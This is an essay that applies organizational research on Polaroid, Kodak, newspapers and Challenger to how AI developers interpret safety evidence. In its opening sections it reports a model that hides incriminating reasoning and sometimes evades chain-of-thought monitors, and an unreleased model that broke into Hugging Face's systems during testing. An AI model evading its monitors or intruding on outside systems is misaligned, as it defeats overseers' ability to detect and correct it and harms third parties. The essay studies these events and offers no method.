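# Managerial cognition and inertia as predictors of how AI developers respond to safety evidence

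## What is managerial cognition, and what safety evidence do AI developers have to interpret?

Managerial cognition means the beliefs, categories and habits of attention through which managers interpret information. Organizational researchers have used the idea for decades to explain why capable firms misread changes that later harmed them. Companies that develop advanced AI face a similar problem, because their staff keep producing findings about whether a product is dangerous, and many of these findings can reasonably be interpreted in more than one way.

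OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had such a finding when it released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The company monitors its models partly through their chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. Tests showed that Astra put less incriminating material into that reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and could sometimes evade the monitors. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives two readings of this result, both consistent with the data. The reassuring reading is that the finding comes largely from tests in which staff told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. The other is that the decline is a trend to take seriously, because the company wants to keep relying on this kind of monitoring. OpenAI released the model and kept investigating.

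If managerial cognition shapes which reading of the safety evidence prevails at a company, outsiders should be able to predict that reading better if they know what its leaders pay attention to, what kind of company they think they run, and how heavily they have committed themselves to earlier choices. If leaders instead read the evidence correctly and carry on because rivals and investors leave them little choice, their incentives will predict most of what they do, and knowing their beliefs will add little.

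### Attention and mental models

Research on managerial cognition starts from the premise that managers cannot attend to everything relevant to a decision. Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, argued this in 1947 and held that organizations exist in part to steer managers' attention. Jonaityte and Warglien describe how they do so in *Attention and organizations*. People at the top of a hierarchy settle the broad questions first, which narrows the choices left to people lower down. A division of labor gives each person certain tasks, and so directs what that person notices. In 1958, Dearborn and Simon documented a side effect of dividing work this way: industrial executives saw the aspects of a situation that related to their own department's goals.

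Organizational attention is the limited time and thought that decision-makers give to some issues and not to others. William Ocasio later built a theory of the firm on it, called the attention-based view. Attention determines which findings managers consider. Their conclusions then depend on their mental models, which are simplified pictures of how the business works and what makes it succeed. Two executives can each spend an hour on the same test report and reach opposite conclusions, because one sees a release as the way a company learns what its product does, and the other sees it as the last point at which a mistake is easy to fix.

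Inertia is an organization's tendency to continue on its course after evidence that it should change. Much of the research concerns incumbents, firms already established in a market when a new technology arrives. The definition is hard to apply to AI companies because continuing is inertia only if the evidence called for a change, and informed people disagree about whether it did when the feared disaster has not happened. Anyone who accuses a company of inertia therefore has to start with what the evidence showed at the time.

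### Evaluation results, incident reports and safety research

Safety evidence is the evaluation results, incident reports and research findings that bear on whether an AI system is dangerous. An evaluation is a test that a developer or an outside specialist runs on a model, often to see whether it has reached a level of ability the developer defined in advance as dangerous. OpenAI's highest level for cyberattack skills, "Critical", covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. After running more tests, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that it believed the model met the threshold.

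The results behind that judgment were mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model, reports a perfect score on one public benchmark but adds that the model's earlier exposure to old flaws may have inflated it. Irregular, an outside security lab, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts ran longer laboratory trials, in which the model did defeat a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. A manager could find reasons for either doubt or worry in these results.

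How a company treats an unclear result therefore matters a good deal. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, OpenAI states that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. A company with the opposite habit could have responded to the August results by announcing that no test had yet shown Astra to be over the threshold. Jonaityte and Warglien recount a 1954 study of company accounting in which Simon and his colleagues noticed a related split. Managers used figures as a score card, to learn whether they were doing well or badly, and also to find problems that needed a closer look. A safety team that uses a threshold only as a score card will learn whether it has passed, but may miss problems that the result could have helped it find.

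Incident reports describe events that have already happened, including near misses, which could have caused serious harm but did not because of luck or a late catch. During a test in the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had a monitoring system but was not running it on that model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs because it considered those the highest-risk work. A modest inference is that staff had a mental model of where danger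 would come from and put their monitors there.

Managers will find an incident harder to dismiss as artificial than a test result, but they can still treat it as a one-off. Incident reports also depend on what people choose to pass on. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that rewarding accident-free work can encourage people not to report accidents.

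Safety research covers questions that reach beyond one model, such as why a dangerous behavior appears or whether a safeguard will keep working. The tests described at the start measured a drop in how well staff could monitor Astra, and finding the cause of that drop is a research problem. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter of October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni recall that before joining OpenAI they had started a position paper with people from across the industry, and that its title called this kind of monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity". Korbak later worked at OpenAI on the root cause of the drop. The three wrote the letter after the company had fired them. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they allege that OpenAI punished them for speaking out on safety or for working with outside researchers, and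 OpenAI says that they mishandled sensitive information. Research of this sort often has no release date or threshold attached, so no particular manager has to respond to it by a deadline.

### From the evaluator to the chief executive

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets out how an evaluation result moves through the company.

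Before a release, evaluators run automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that the company set beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report, with notes on anything that should affect their interpretation, and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company. The group may conclude that the model has crossed a capability threshold and recommend safeguards, or it may ask for deeper study, for example by outside experts. If the scores stayed below their indicative thresholds, it may recommend no further action. When a model needs safeguards, staff write a Safeguards Report that describes them and estimates the remaining risk, and the group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient.

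The group only makes recommendations, and "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or the chief executive's designee, makes the final decision. Leadership can reject the recommendation, accept the remaining risk, or decide without the group's participation. It also appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms. A committee of the board can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. According to the advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026), agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require the directors to consider only OpenAI's mission in safety and security decisions. OpenAI's rules at least identify who decides. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined twelve developers' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found it unclear who holds the final decision or a veto.

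Several people have already interpreted a finding by the time it reaches the chief executive. Evaluators have chosen which observations to put in the report, and the advisory group has turned the report into a recommendation. Under the framework, the group is also supposed to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is sensible when the size of a flaw is known, but it favors a smaller response even when the size is unknown.

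OpenAI has a separate response plan for incidents, which it may learn about from automated monitors, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff first decide whether the event counts as an AI safety incident and how severe it is. Research reaches the advisory group through periodic reviews, and the group then considers whether the evidence justifies changing the company's practices or the framework.

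OpenAI disputes a Financial Times report that it disbanded its preparedness team, the evaluators who assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) notes in an update that OpenAI says the team remains. The advisory group and the board committee still existed in October, when Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to both.

### Levels of response

At the end of the path, the company either acts on the safety evidence or carries on as before. The level of response is how far its action goes, and five levels are enough to compare cases.

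| Level | What changes | What stays as planned |
|---|---|---|
| No action | Nothing | Everything |
| Local fix | A safeguard, a test or a procedure | The schedule and the goals |
| Delay | The date of a release or another step | The step itself |
| Pause | Training, testing or use of a model stops for a time | The intention to resume |
| Change of strategy | What the company sets out to build, or the conditions on which it will build it | Only what fits the new aims |

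The scale measures how far a response departs from the plan, regardless of cost. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI introduced monitoring that, by its own estimate, uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. This is expensive but still a local fix, because training continues. That August, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned run on hold without giving an end date. A delay followed at the end of September, when the company pulled a model release over security worries and GPT-6.1 looked likely to arrive late (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*). A change of strategy would be a larger step, such as giving up a line of models. The August measures did not go that far, since OpenAI released Astra 27 days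 after announcing that it could not rule out the Critical level.

One episode can thus contain several levels of response. A fair comparison of developers considers the highest level each one reached, how long the measure lasted, and how much of the work it covered. The company's own word for the measure is a poor guide to its strength. For example, the OpenAI framework requires a halt to further development of a model at the Critical level until the company has *specified* safeguards that would meet the standard. Specifying safeguards takes less time than building them, so under this clause alone a halt could last a few days, although another clause requires sufficient safeguards during development.

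A published statement does not by itself count as a response, because a company can announce an intention without changing a model or a schedule. On August 18, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The rewrite was a plan, whereas the two-week pause OpenAI disclosed the same day was an action it had already taken. Plans can also be delayed. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but the rewrite was still under way eleven days after the company could no longer rule out that level for Astra.

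Loose wording weakens promises further. Stelling and colleagues, who scored the twelve frameworks between 8% and 34%, found the commitments too vague for outsiders to predict a company's decisions or tell whether the company had kept them. Most of the developers used phrases such as "may consider" even for a step as serious as pausing development.

Companies' statements deserve some weight. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. Outsiders also know of many actions only because the company described them. For example, the only evidence for the two-week pause is OpenAI's own account. A statement is stronger evidence if it gives the date and scope of something the company has already done, and if something outside the company's control supports it, such as a missed release date or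 an independent evaluator's report. Silence also needs careful interpretation, because a company can fix a problem without telling anyone.

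## Why have established firms misread new technologies?

Researchers who study older industries already know which firms failed. Polaroid, the maker of instant cameras, declared bankruptcy in 2001, and Kodak, which had dominated amateur photography for about a century, followed in 2012. Both had depended on profits from film, a business that digital photography took away. Hindsight makes it easy to blame managers for missing what they could not have known, so the most useful studies reconstruct what managers believed and did before the outcome was known.

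Cognition is only one common explanation for such failures. Economists emphasize incentives, because a company that earns monopoly profits from an old product has little reason to fund a new one that would replace it. Other scholars emphasize routines, the repeatable procedures that let a large company deliver consistent results but also make it slow to change. Scholars of managerial cognition add that managers with the money and skills to change may still misjudge a new technology because they interpret it through a mental model learned from the old one.

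### Polaroid's belief in film

The best-known case for this last explanation comes from Tripsas and Gavetti's (2000) study of Polaroid, *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*. Polaroid's skills did not fall behind when imaging became digital, as earlier theory would have predicted on the grounds that companies learn mostly by extending what they already know. The company set up a digital imaging group in 1981 and a microelectronics laboratory in 1986. By 1989 it was spending more than 40% of its research budget on digital imaging, according to Davies's *Polaroid*, a set of MIT lecture slides that draws on the study.

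In the mid-1980s the group tried to build a digital version of the classic Polaroid camera that would print its own pictures, but neither image capture nor printing was good enough yet for a product that would sell. Gavetti recounts in Tuck School of Business' *The Business Case For An Open Mind* that the engineers then turned to a digital camera without a printer. By 1993 they had a working megapixel prototype for the consumer market, arguably the first of its kind.

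Senior managers looked at this camera with two beliefs in mind. They thought that technological breakthroughs create new markets, so a company should do large-scale research and has little need to ask customers first. They also thought that photography companies make their money on whatever customers have to keep buying. Polaroid sold its cameras at or below cost and earned its profit on film, an arrangement known as the razor-and-blade model. Tripsas and Gavetti quote a manager as saying "we make money with the film".

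The managers had learned both beliefs from experience. Davies notes that Polaroid's sales grew by 23% a year and its profits by 17% from the late 1940s to the late 1970s. When Kodak entered the instant-photography market in 1976, Polaroid forced it out by 1985 and later collected $925 million in damages.

The two beliefs had opposite effects on digital imaging. The belief in research kept the engineers funded for years. The belief about film worked against them once they had something to sell, because digital cameras don't use film. Senior managers won the argument, and the group had to turn to a digital X-ray machine, which failed commercially. In 1993, the year of the prototype, Polaroid sold its microelectronics laboratory to MIT. It didn't launch its PDC-2000 digital camera until 1996, for roughly $3,000 to $5,000. Digital imaging took 66% of the research budget that year, yet established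 products still brought in more than 90% of revenue in 1997. A large research budget is therefore weak evidence that a company's leaders have changed their minds about how the business works.

The engineers and senior managers saw the same prototype, but according to Gavetti, the engineers believed that digital cameras were the future of photography and did not care that the product broke with the old business model. According to Enterprise Garage, a business blog that summarizes the study, Polaroid had hired some of these engineers from outside, while many longer-serving employees feared that decades of knowledge would lose its value. People who had not built their careers on film would find it easier to imagine photography without it. This fits Dearborn and Simon's finding that executives notice the parts of a situation that concern their own department, although here the two groups also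 differed in past experience.

Polaroid's leaders saw digital technology coming, but the company misjudged what it would do to prints. In 1993, The Christian Science Monitor's *Polaroid Waits for Research Payoff* reported a forecast that photography would grow by no more than about 3% a year, while imaging could grow by 9 or 10%, and a plan to invest the profits from photography in imaging. *Polaroid into digital* describes a sheet from 1991 in which the company correctly told shareholders that businesses would convert images into computer files. The sheet's illustration showed a Polaroid print on the way to a scanner, because whoever prepared it assumed that prints would survive the new technology.

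Even the belief about film was not plainly wrong. Polaroid eventually sold many digital cameras, and at one point only Sony sold more. But InternetNews' *Opal, Onyx Spell Future for Polaroid* describes that market as fiercely competitive, with low margins, and quotes Polaroid's chief executive, Gary DiCamillo, as saying there was "very little profit in selling cameras". DiCamillo expected the profit in digital imaging to come from consumables, as it had with film. The managers may have been right that cameras earned little and wrong that another consumable would replace film as the source of profit. Tripsas and Gavetti show convincingly that the belief shaped what Polaroid developed and sold, but they cannot show that an earlier camera would have saved the company.

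### What chief executives wrote about fiber optics

One company's history can reveal how a belief steers investment, but we have to compare companies to learn whether those whose leaders think differently also act differently. In *Cognition, capabilities, and incentives*, Kaplan (2008) followed 71 communications firms through the shift to fiber optics, which carries data through glass fibers as pulses of light. She tested whether a firm's later investment in optical technologies was associated with what its chief executive paid attention to, what the firm was able to do, and what it stood to gain.

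Researchers cannot observe a chief executive's attention directly, especially years later. Kaplan measured it using letters to shareholders, in which the head of a company reviews the year in its annual report, by counting how much of each letter concerned optical technology. Companies publish these letters every year in much the same form, so researchers can compare them across firms and over time. Unlike an interview given a decade later, the letters also cannot be influenced by knowledge of how things turned out.

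The measure has weaknesses. Chief executives write these letters to persuade investors, often with help from their staff, and may mention a technology because it is fashionable. A word count also shows little about reasoning, since a chief executive who calls fiber optics the company's future might score about the same as one who calls it an expensive distraction. The method measures organizational attention fairly well but mental models only indirectly.

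Kaplan found that cognition, capabilities and incentives each mattered separately. Attention, as measured in the letters, still helped explain firms' responses after she accounted for their incentives, so the letters did not merely reflect those incentives. Firms changed most when all three factors favored the new technology. An attentive chief executive could also move a firm to invest when the organizational factors were lacking. This result bears on the dispute over whether AI developers' beliefs or their incentives explain what they do, because both helped explain what firms did, at least in the industry Kaplan studied.

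A second study asked when firms acted. Eggers and Kaplan (2009), in *Cognition and Renewal*, examined how quickly communications firms entered the market for fiber-optic products. They used a hazard rate model, a statistical method for events that happen to some subjects early, to some late and to others not at all. At each point in time, the model considers only the firms that have not yet entered and estimates how likely each is to do so next. Firms that never entered therefore still contribute information, whereas a simple average of entry dates would leave them out. In a common form of the model, the rate of entry at time *t* is

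*h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁N + b₂I + b₃E + …)*

*h₀(t)* is a baseline rate shared by all firms. *N* is the chief executive's attention to the new technology, *I* is attention to the industry it affects, and *E* is attention to existing technologies. The remaining terms cover other characteristics of the firm. A positive coefficient *b* means faster entry, and a negative one means slower entry. If exp(*b₁*) were 1.2, one more unit of attention to the new technology would go with a 20% higher rate of entry at any given time.

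Eggers and Kaplan found that attention to the emerging technology and to the affected industry was associated with faster entry, while attention to existing technologies was associated with slower progress. The last result makes sense if attention is limited, since a chief executive absorbed in the current product has less time for its successor. They also found that attention to the emerging technology may amplify the effect of a firm's orientation toward the industry. In Kaplan's earlier study, cognition made up for what an organization lacked, but here it seems to add most when the organization is already oriented toward the industry. Both results can be true, since one study measured investment and the other measured the timing of entry, but they would lead to different predictions about a poorly prepared firm.

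The letters came before the investment, which supports the idea that attention matters but does not prove that attention caused the investment. A company that has already decided to enter a market may have its chief executive prepare shareholders for the news, and a large customer's demand could lead to both the letter and the investment. An outsider who reads a letter full of references to optics has reason to expect the firm to enter earlier than an otherwise similar firm, but cannot predict the year. The findings do not show how well similar text measures would forecast the behavior of AI developers.

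### Why newspapers spent money on the internet and changed little

Polaroid spent heavily on a new technology and still behaved much as before. Clark Gilbert of Harvard University offered a way to describe this in *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005), which drew on newspapers facing the internet. Gilbert distinguished resource rigidity, a failure to change where a company puts its money and people, from routine rigidity, a failure to change the processes that use them. A newspaper that hires a web team has overcome resource rigidity, but it still has routine rigidity if the team spends its day copying printed articles onto a website.

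Many newspapers seem to have responded to the threat of the internet by reproducing their printed editions online. In a survey described in the journalism magazine Nieman Reports, researchers interviewed the online managers of the top 100 American newspapers in the fall of 2000, and 54% called the internet a powerful or extremely powerful threat to their organization. About half of the papers took more than 75% of their sites' content from the printed edition. These figures alone do not show that the papers whose managers saw a threat were the ones that reused so much print content.

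Gilbert argued that a sense of threat reduces a firm's inertia about where it invests but increases its inertia about how it works. Managers can easily postpone an opportunity, because a new venture looks small beside the existing business and they can revisit it next year. When the same change seems likely to destroy the existing business, they find the money. But managers who feel threatened also tend to centralize decisions, run fewer experiments and rely on what they know. The new money then goes into defending the old product, as when a newspaper builds a website that reproduces its print edition.

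As a remedy, Gilbert proposed a separate unit for the new business. Senior managers at the parent company could continue to see the internet as a threat and fund a response, while people in the unit treated it as an opportunity and experimented. In *Change in the presence of residual fit*, Gilbert (2006) followed one newspaper organization's response to digital publishing over time and concluded that the two views can coexist within a firm.

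Later work supports the distinction between money and routines better than it supports Gilbert's account of threat. König, Graf-Vlachy and Schöberl (2020), in *Opportunity/Threat Perception and Inertia in Response to Discontinuous Change*, repeated Gilbert's study with German book retailers and European mobile telecom companies. They found that a perceived threat was neither necessary nor sufficient for moving resources, whereas Gilbert had treated it as both. ESCP business school summarizes their results in *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*.

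They explained the difference by splitting "threat" into two questions: whether managers expect to lose or gain, and how much control they feel they have over the outcome. Managers freed up money in response to a possible loss only when they felt a medium degree of control. A possible gain could also lead them to free up money, as long as they felt in control. A comparison of four Italian newspapers by SDA Bocconi Insight is consistent with this. One sports daily launched its own website with a dedicated online platform in 1997 because its managers expected print and digital media to strengthen each other. Managers at the other three papers were less confident that this would happen. Alarm is thus one of several things that can lead a company to spend more, and a company can announce a large budget for a problem without changing how it works.

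### Kodak saw the change coming

The draft version of *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2022) reports limited evidence of inertia at Kodak and extensive evidence of attempts to change. Kodak is the usual example of a company that ignored the future. One of its engineers, Steve Sasson, built the first portable digital camera in 1975, and in the popular version of the story management buried it to protect film. Vinokurova and Kapoor spent years checking this account against the company's records.

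Their sources are unusually rich. They interviewed 27 people involved in Kodak's digital decisions, who had worked there for 24 years on average. To guard against faulty or flattering memories, they compared the interviews with shareholder letters from 1958 to 2006, regulatory filings, executives' speeches, the employee newspaper and internal technical reports. They used these sources to build a timeline of 24 major decisions between 1972 and 2007, including ten product launches and five changes of leadership.

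The record suggests that Kodak paid attention to digital photography. As early as 1978, it forecast that digital would replace film in the 2000s, which is about when it happened. Managers had sensible objections to Sasson's camera in 1975: it produced low-resolution pictures at high cost, and they doubted that customers wanted to look at their photos on a television screen. Kodak still patented the camera and kept investing. Over the following decades it sold dozens of digital products, set up separate business units for digital technology and hired two chief executives from outside. It spent about the same share of its sales on research as Fujifilm, a rival that survived the transition. In the mid-1990s its leaders even looked for a buyer for the whole company.

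Vinokurova and Kapoor attribute Kodak's failure to other causes. Its leaders wanted digital products to be as profitable as film, and almost none could be. They were uncertain which digital products customers would want, when, and how anyone would make money from them. Early signals about timing were also misleading. Digital cameras went on sale in the mid-1980s, but the consumer market did not take off until the late 1990s, and film kept growing in the meantime. For more than a decade, each year's results showed managers that film was healthy and that digital investments were losing money. Vinokurova and Kapoor call this an "illusion of resilience", a term from earlier work by Adner and Kapoor. Even a manager who foresaw the shift to digital could have struggled to defend another year of losses.

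The published version, Vinokurova and Kapoor (2025), in *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise*, extends the argument to Kodak's ventures outside photography, such as copiers and its $5.1 billion purchase of the drug maker Sterling in 1988. In the abstract, they present Kodak's decline as an example of how hard it is to keep any successful company going, and question whether renewal can work when leaders set high targets in a very uncertain setting.

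This seriously weakens the simple explanation that incumbents fail because their managers do not see what is coming. It weakens Tripsas and Gavetti's account less, because in that account Polaroid also saw the change coming and spent heavily. The two accounts are more similar than their conclusions suggest. Kodak's leaders measured digital products against the profits of film, which Vinokurova and Kapoor describe as a high aspiration. Polaroid's leaders turned down a camera because it would not earn money the way film did, which Tripsas and Gavetti describe as a mental model. A profit target can reflect managers' beliefs about what a good business looks like, or a demand from shareholders that managers privately think is unrealistic. Without evidence of what the managers thought, the same decision fits either description.

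Vinokurova and Kapoor also concede that Kodak showed some cognitive inertia in the 1970s. Its Ektaprint copier, introduced in the middle of that decade, was good enough to alarm Xerox, the market leader. But copier companies rented machines directly to customers and charged by the copy, while Kodak was used to selling through dealers. Its managers never built the national sales and service organization needed to challenge Xerox. The legal description of Kodak's business in its annual filings also hardly changed between 1971 and 1993, a period that included most of its early digital work. Kodak clearly had many digital projects, but it is harder to establish how far its leaders had revised their idea of the company. Activity alone did not settle that question at Polaroid either.

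A firm's failure does not prove that its managers misread a new technology. Kodak had the largest share of the digital camera market in the mid-2000s and still went bankrupt, which weakens the assumption that Polaroid would have survived if its managers had listened to the engineers. Showing that managers misread a technology requires a record of what they believed at the time, evidence then available that contradicted the belief, and a decision that would probably have been different without it. The Polaroid study comes close to meeting this standard for the decision to sideline the digital camera. For Kodak, the 1978 forecasts count against any claim that the managers did not know.

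### How far the evidence goes

The best-supported finding is that foresight and research spending do not guarantee that a company will change. Studies of Polaroid and Kodak both find this, though their conclusions otherwise differ, and Gilbert's research on newspapers is consistent with it. There is also good evidence that a chief executive's attention is associated with what a company does next, even after accounting for the company's skills and incentives. That evidence is correlational and comes from two studies of one industry during one technological shift, both involving Sarah Kaplan.

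There is also statistical evidence that routines, apart from anyone's beliefs, can limit how firms respond to new technology. *Dynamic or static capabilities* (2009) followed the photography industry over a decade in which many firms adopted ISO 9000, a certification program that requires them to document and standardize their processes. Firms that used such practices more responded less to new generations of digital technology, and the effect was stronger for incumbents than for firms entering from other industries. Some of what looks like a stubborn mental model may therefore result from ordinary procedures adopted without the new technology in mind. In *Technology, Identity, and Inertia Through the Lens of "The Digital Photography Company"*, Tripsas later added a company's identity to the possible obstacles.

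The most specific claim, that a particular belief led managers to reject a particular product, rests mainly on Polaroid. The claim is plausible and well documented, but researchers chose Polaroid knowing that it was in trouble. They less often study cognitive inertia at firms that prospered under leaders with equally firm beliefs, because those leaders' stubbornness looks like good judgment afterward. Until someone counts those firms too, researchers can explain how a fixed belief harms a company much better than they can estimate how often one does.

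## Does research on missed markets carry over to warnings of danger?

Polaroid and Kodak suffered the losses from their own mistakes when customers left. An AI developer that misreads safety evidence may lose nothing at first, while people outside the company suffer the harm. We therefore can't assume that research on missed markets applies to warnings of danger.

### How AI developers differ from Polaroid and Kodak

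The firms in the earlier studies were mostly incumbents with an old product to protect, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, started as challengers. The theory can still apply to them because inertia requires only an established course, and both companies now have one. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* counts Anthropic among the world's three "frontier labs", the developers of the most advanced models. These companies raise money on the expectation that each model will lead to a more capable one. A finding that nobody can control such models would threaten this plan much as digital cameras threatened film. The plan is far younger than Polaroid's film business, though, so leaders may find it easier to give up.

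AI developers also hear many warnings from their own staff. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit in 2026 because he feared that AI would wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within about ten years at 10%. Jones (2026) reports both warnings in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* and dismisses them as hype without evidence. Whatever the warnings' merit, leaders whose own scientists say such things publicly almost certainly know about the concern. But they may still misjudge how much weight it deserves, as Polaroid's senior managers did when they heard from their own engineers and overruled them.

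A more serious problem for the comparison is that the harm from AI may fall on outsiders. Kodak's leaders had good reason to want an accurate forecast, because a wrong one could ruin their own company. An AI developer's leaders may keep the profits from a risky release while strangers bear most of the harm. At the workshop recorded by the National Academies, Aiha Nguyen of the research institute Data & Society said that power can determine how much risk is acceptable and who carries it. Leaders who expect others to bear the harm might understand a warning and carry on anyway. This argument is weaker for the worst outcomes, such as human extinction, because the leaders would be harmed too.

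Evidence of danger can also advertise a product. A film company gains nothing by publishing proof that film is dying, but the power that makes an AI model dangerous may also attract customers and investors. Serazio (2026) makes this argument in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, and Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) adds that warnings of extinction haven't hurt business. In 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release to the general public. It gave a group of organizations access and $100 million in usage credits so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. The AI critic Gary Marcus points out in *The revenge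 of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic's valuation jumped after the warnings, and that two months later the company added safeguards and put the model on sale.

This sequence does not show that Anthropic exaggerated, because investors would also pay more for a model that really was that capable, and safety frameworks are supposed to allow a release once safeguards exist. The sales-pitch argument also fits some findings much better than others. A report that a model can break into well-protected systems may help sell it, but OpenAI gained no obvious advantage from admitting that it had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. A fast, public response is therefore weaker evidence of concern when the finding is about capability than when it is about the company having lost control of something.

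### The O-rings and the normalization of deviance

Organizations outside AI have also had to interpret evidence of a hazard, and a well-documented case is the space shuttle Challenger. On January 28, 1986, hot gas leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets, and the shuttle broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. Morton Thiokol built the boosters under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Each joint had two rubber seals called O-rings, the second as a backup.

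The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem back to 1977, when a test showed that the booster joint opened under pressure instead of closing as its designers had expected. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable, but Thiokol's engineers doubted that the result mattered much. Neither organization expected hot gas to touch the joint's O-rings. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into one of them.

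NASA and Thiokol responded to further damage by accepting more of it. After a flight in February 1984, they relied on a calculation that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches and a laboratory test in which a ring still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. Managers cleared the next flight on this narrow margin. In April 1985, gas eroded a ring near a booster's nozzle by 0.171 inches, almost twice the calculated maximum, and damaged the backup ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, imposed a formal launch constraint and then waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's. His staff had concluded that the ring had never sealed and that a leak test at higher pressure would catch such cases. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the calculation had failed for the nozzle joint, he should also have doubted it for the others.

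The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalization of deviance. People accept a departure from what they expected, nothing terrible happens, and the departure becomes the new standard. In *System Effects*, she explains why the warnings looked less alarming at the time than they do now. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none. Others seemed to result from circumstances unlikely to recur. Eventually damage became so common that engineers took it as a sign that the boosters were working as predicted.

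Vaughan does not think the managers were reckless. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she recalls discovering that actions she had thought violated NASA's rules complied with them. Waiving a requirement, for example, was a formal procedure. NASA halted flights for clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, but tight budgets and schedules left little time to investigate ambiguous ones. Staff who had followed every rule believed they had done everything possible for safety. An AI developer that completes each step of its safety framework could be falsely reassured in the same way.

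On the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers worried about the cold. In their laboratory tests, an O-ring compressed at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal as the joint opened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. The ring has to seal within a fraction of a second after ignition. The managers compared only the flights on which rings had been damaged, and the damage on those flights had no clear relationship with temperature. When the commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four launches with joints at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

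In early 1984, NASA introduced stronger leak tests that blew holes in the protective putty and made damage more common, which complicates this comparison. But the commission's records show a similar pattern if we count only the 15 flights from then on. The joints between booster segments had damage on all four cold flights and on two of the 11 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, there would be only about a 1% chance that the six damaged flights included all four cold ones.

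Even with a complete analysis, the managers could not have known exactly what would happen, because earlier launches had taken place at 53°F to 81°F and Challenger's was planned for 31°F (Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz 2008, *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data*). According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the engineers did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers that flying was unsafe. The managers in effect required proof of danger before they would stop the launch. OpenAI says it treats a model as over a threshold when it can't rule that out, which puts the burden of proof on showing that the model is below the threshold.

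The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that the people who made the final decision to launch were unaware of the recent O-ring problems and of the engineers' continued opposition. Vaughan replies that everyone at NASA knew about the O-rings and that the failure was in how they judged the risk. There is evidence for both views. In August 1985, managers from Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on every case of O-ring erosion and told it that flying was still safe. But several senior officials had never heard of Thiokol's concern about cold.

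NASA changed its procedures after the accident, but it accepted damage from falling foam for years and lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. Vaughan reports that NASA never gave its new safety office the authority the commission had demanded, and that other improvements disappeared over time. She attributes some of this to White House and congressional budget decisions and says nobody can know how much simple forgetting contributed.

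### Two votes against recalling the Ford Pinto

Dennis Gioia was one of the people at Ford who misjudged a hazard, and he later explained his reasoning. In *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (Gioia, 2013; first published in 1992), he describes voting twice against recalling the Pinto, which could catch fire when another vehicle hit it from behind. He had joined Ford in 1972 as a critic of big business who hoped to change it from the inside, and a year later he was coordinating the company's recalls.

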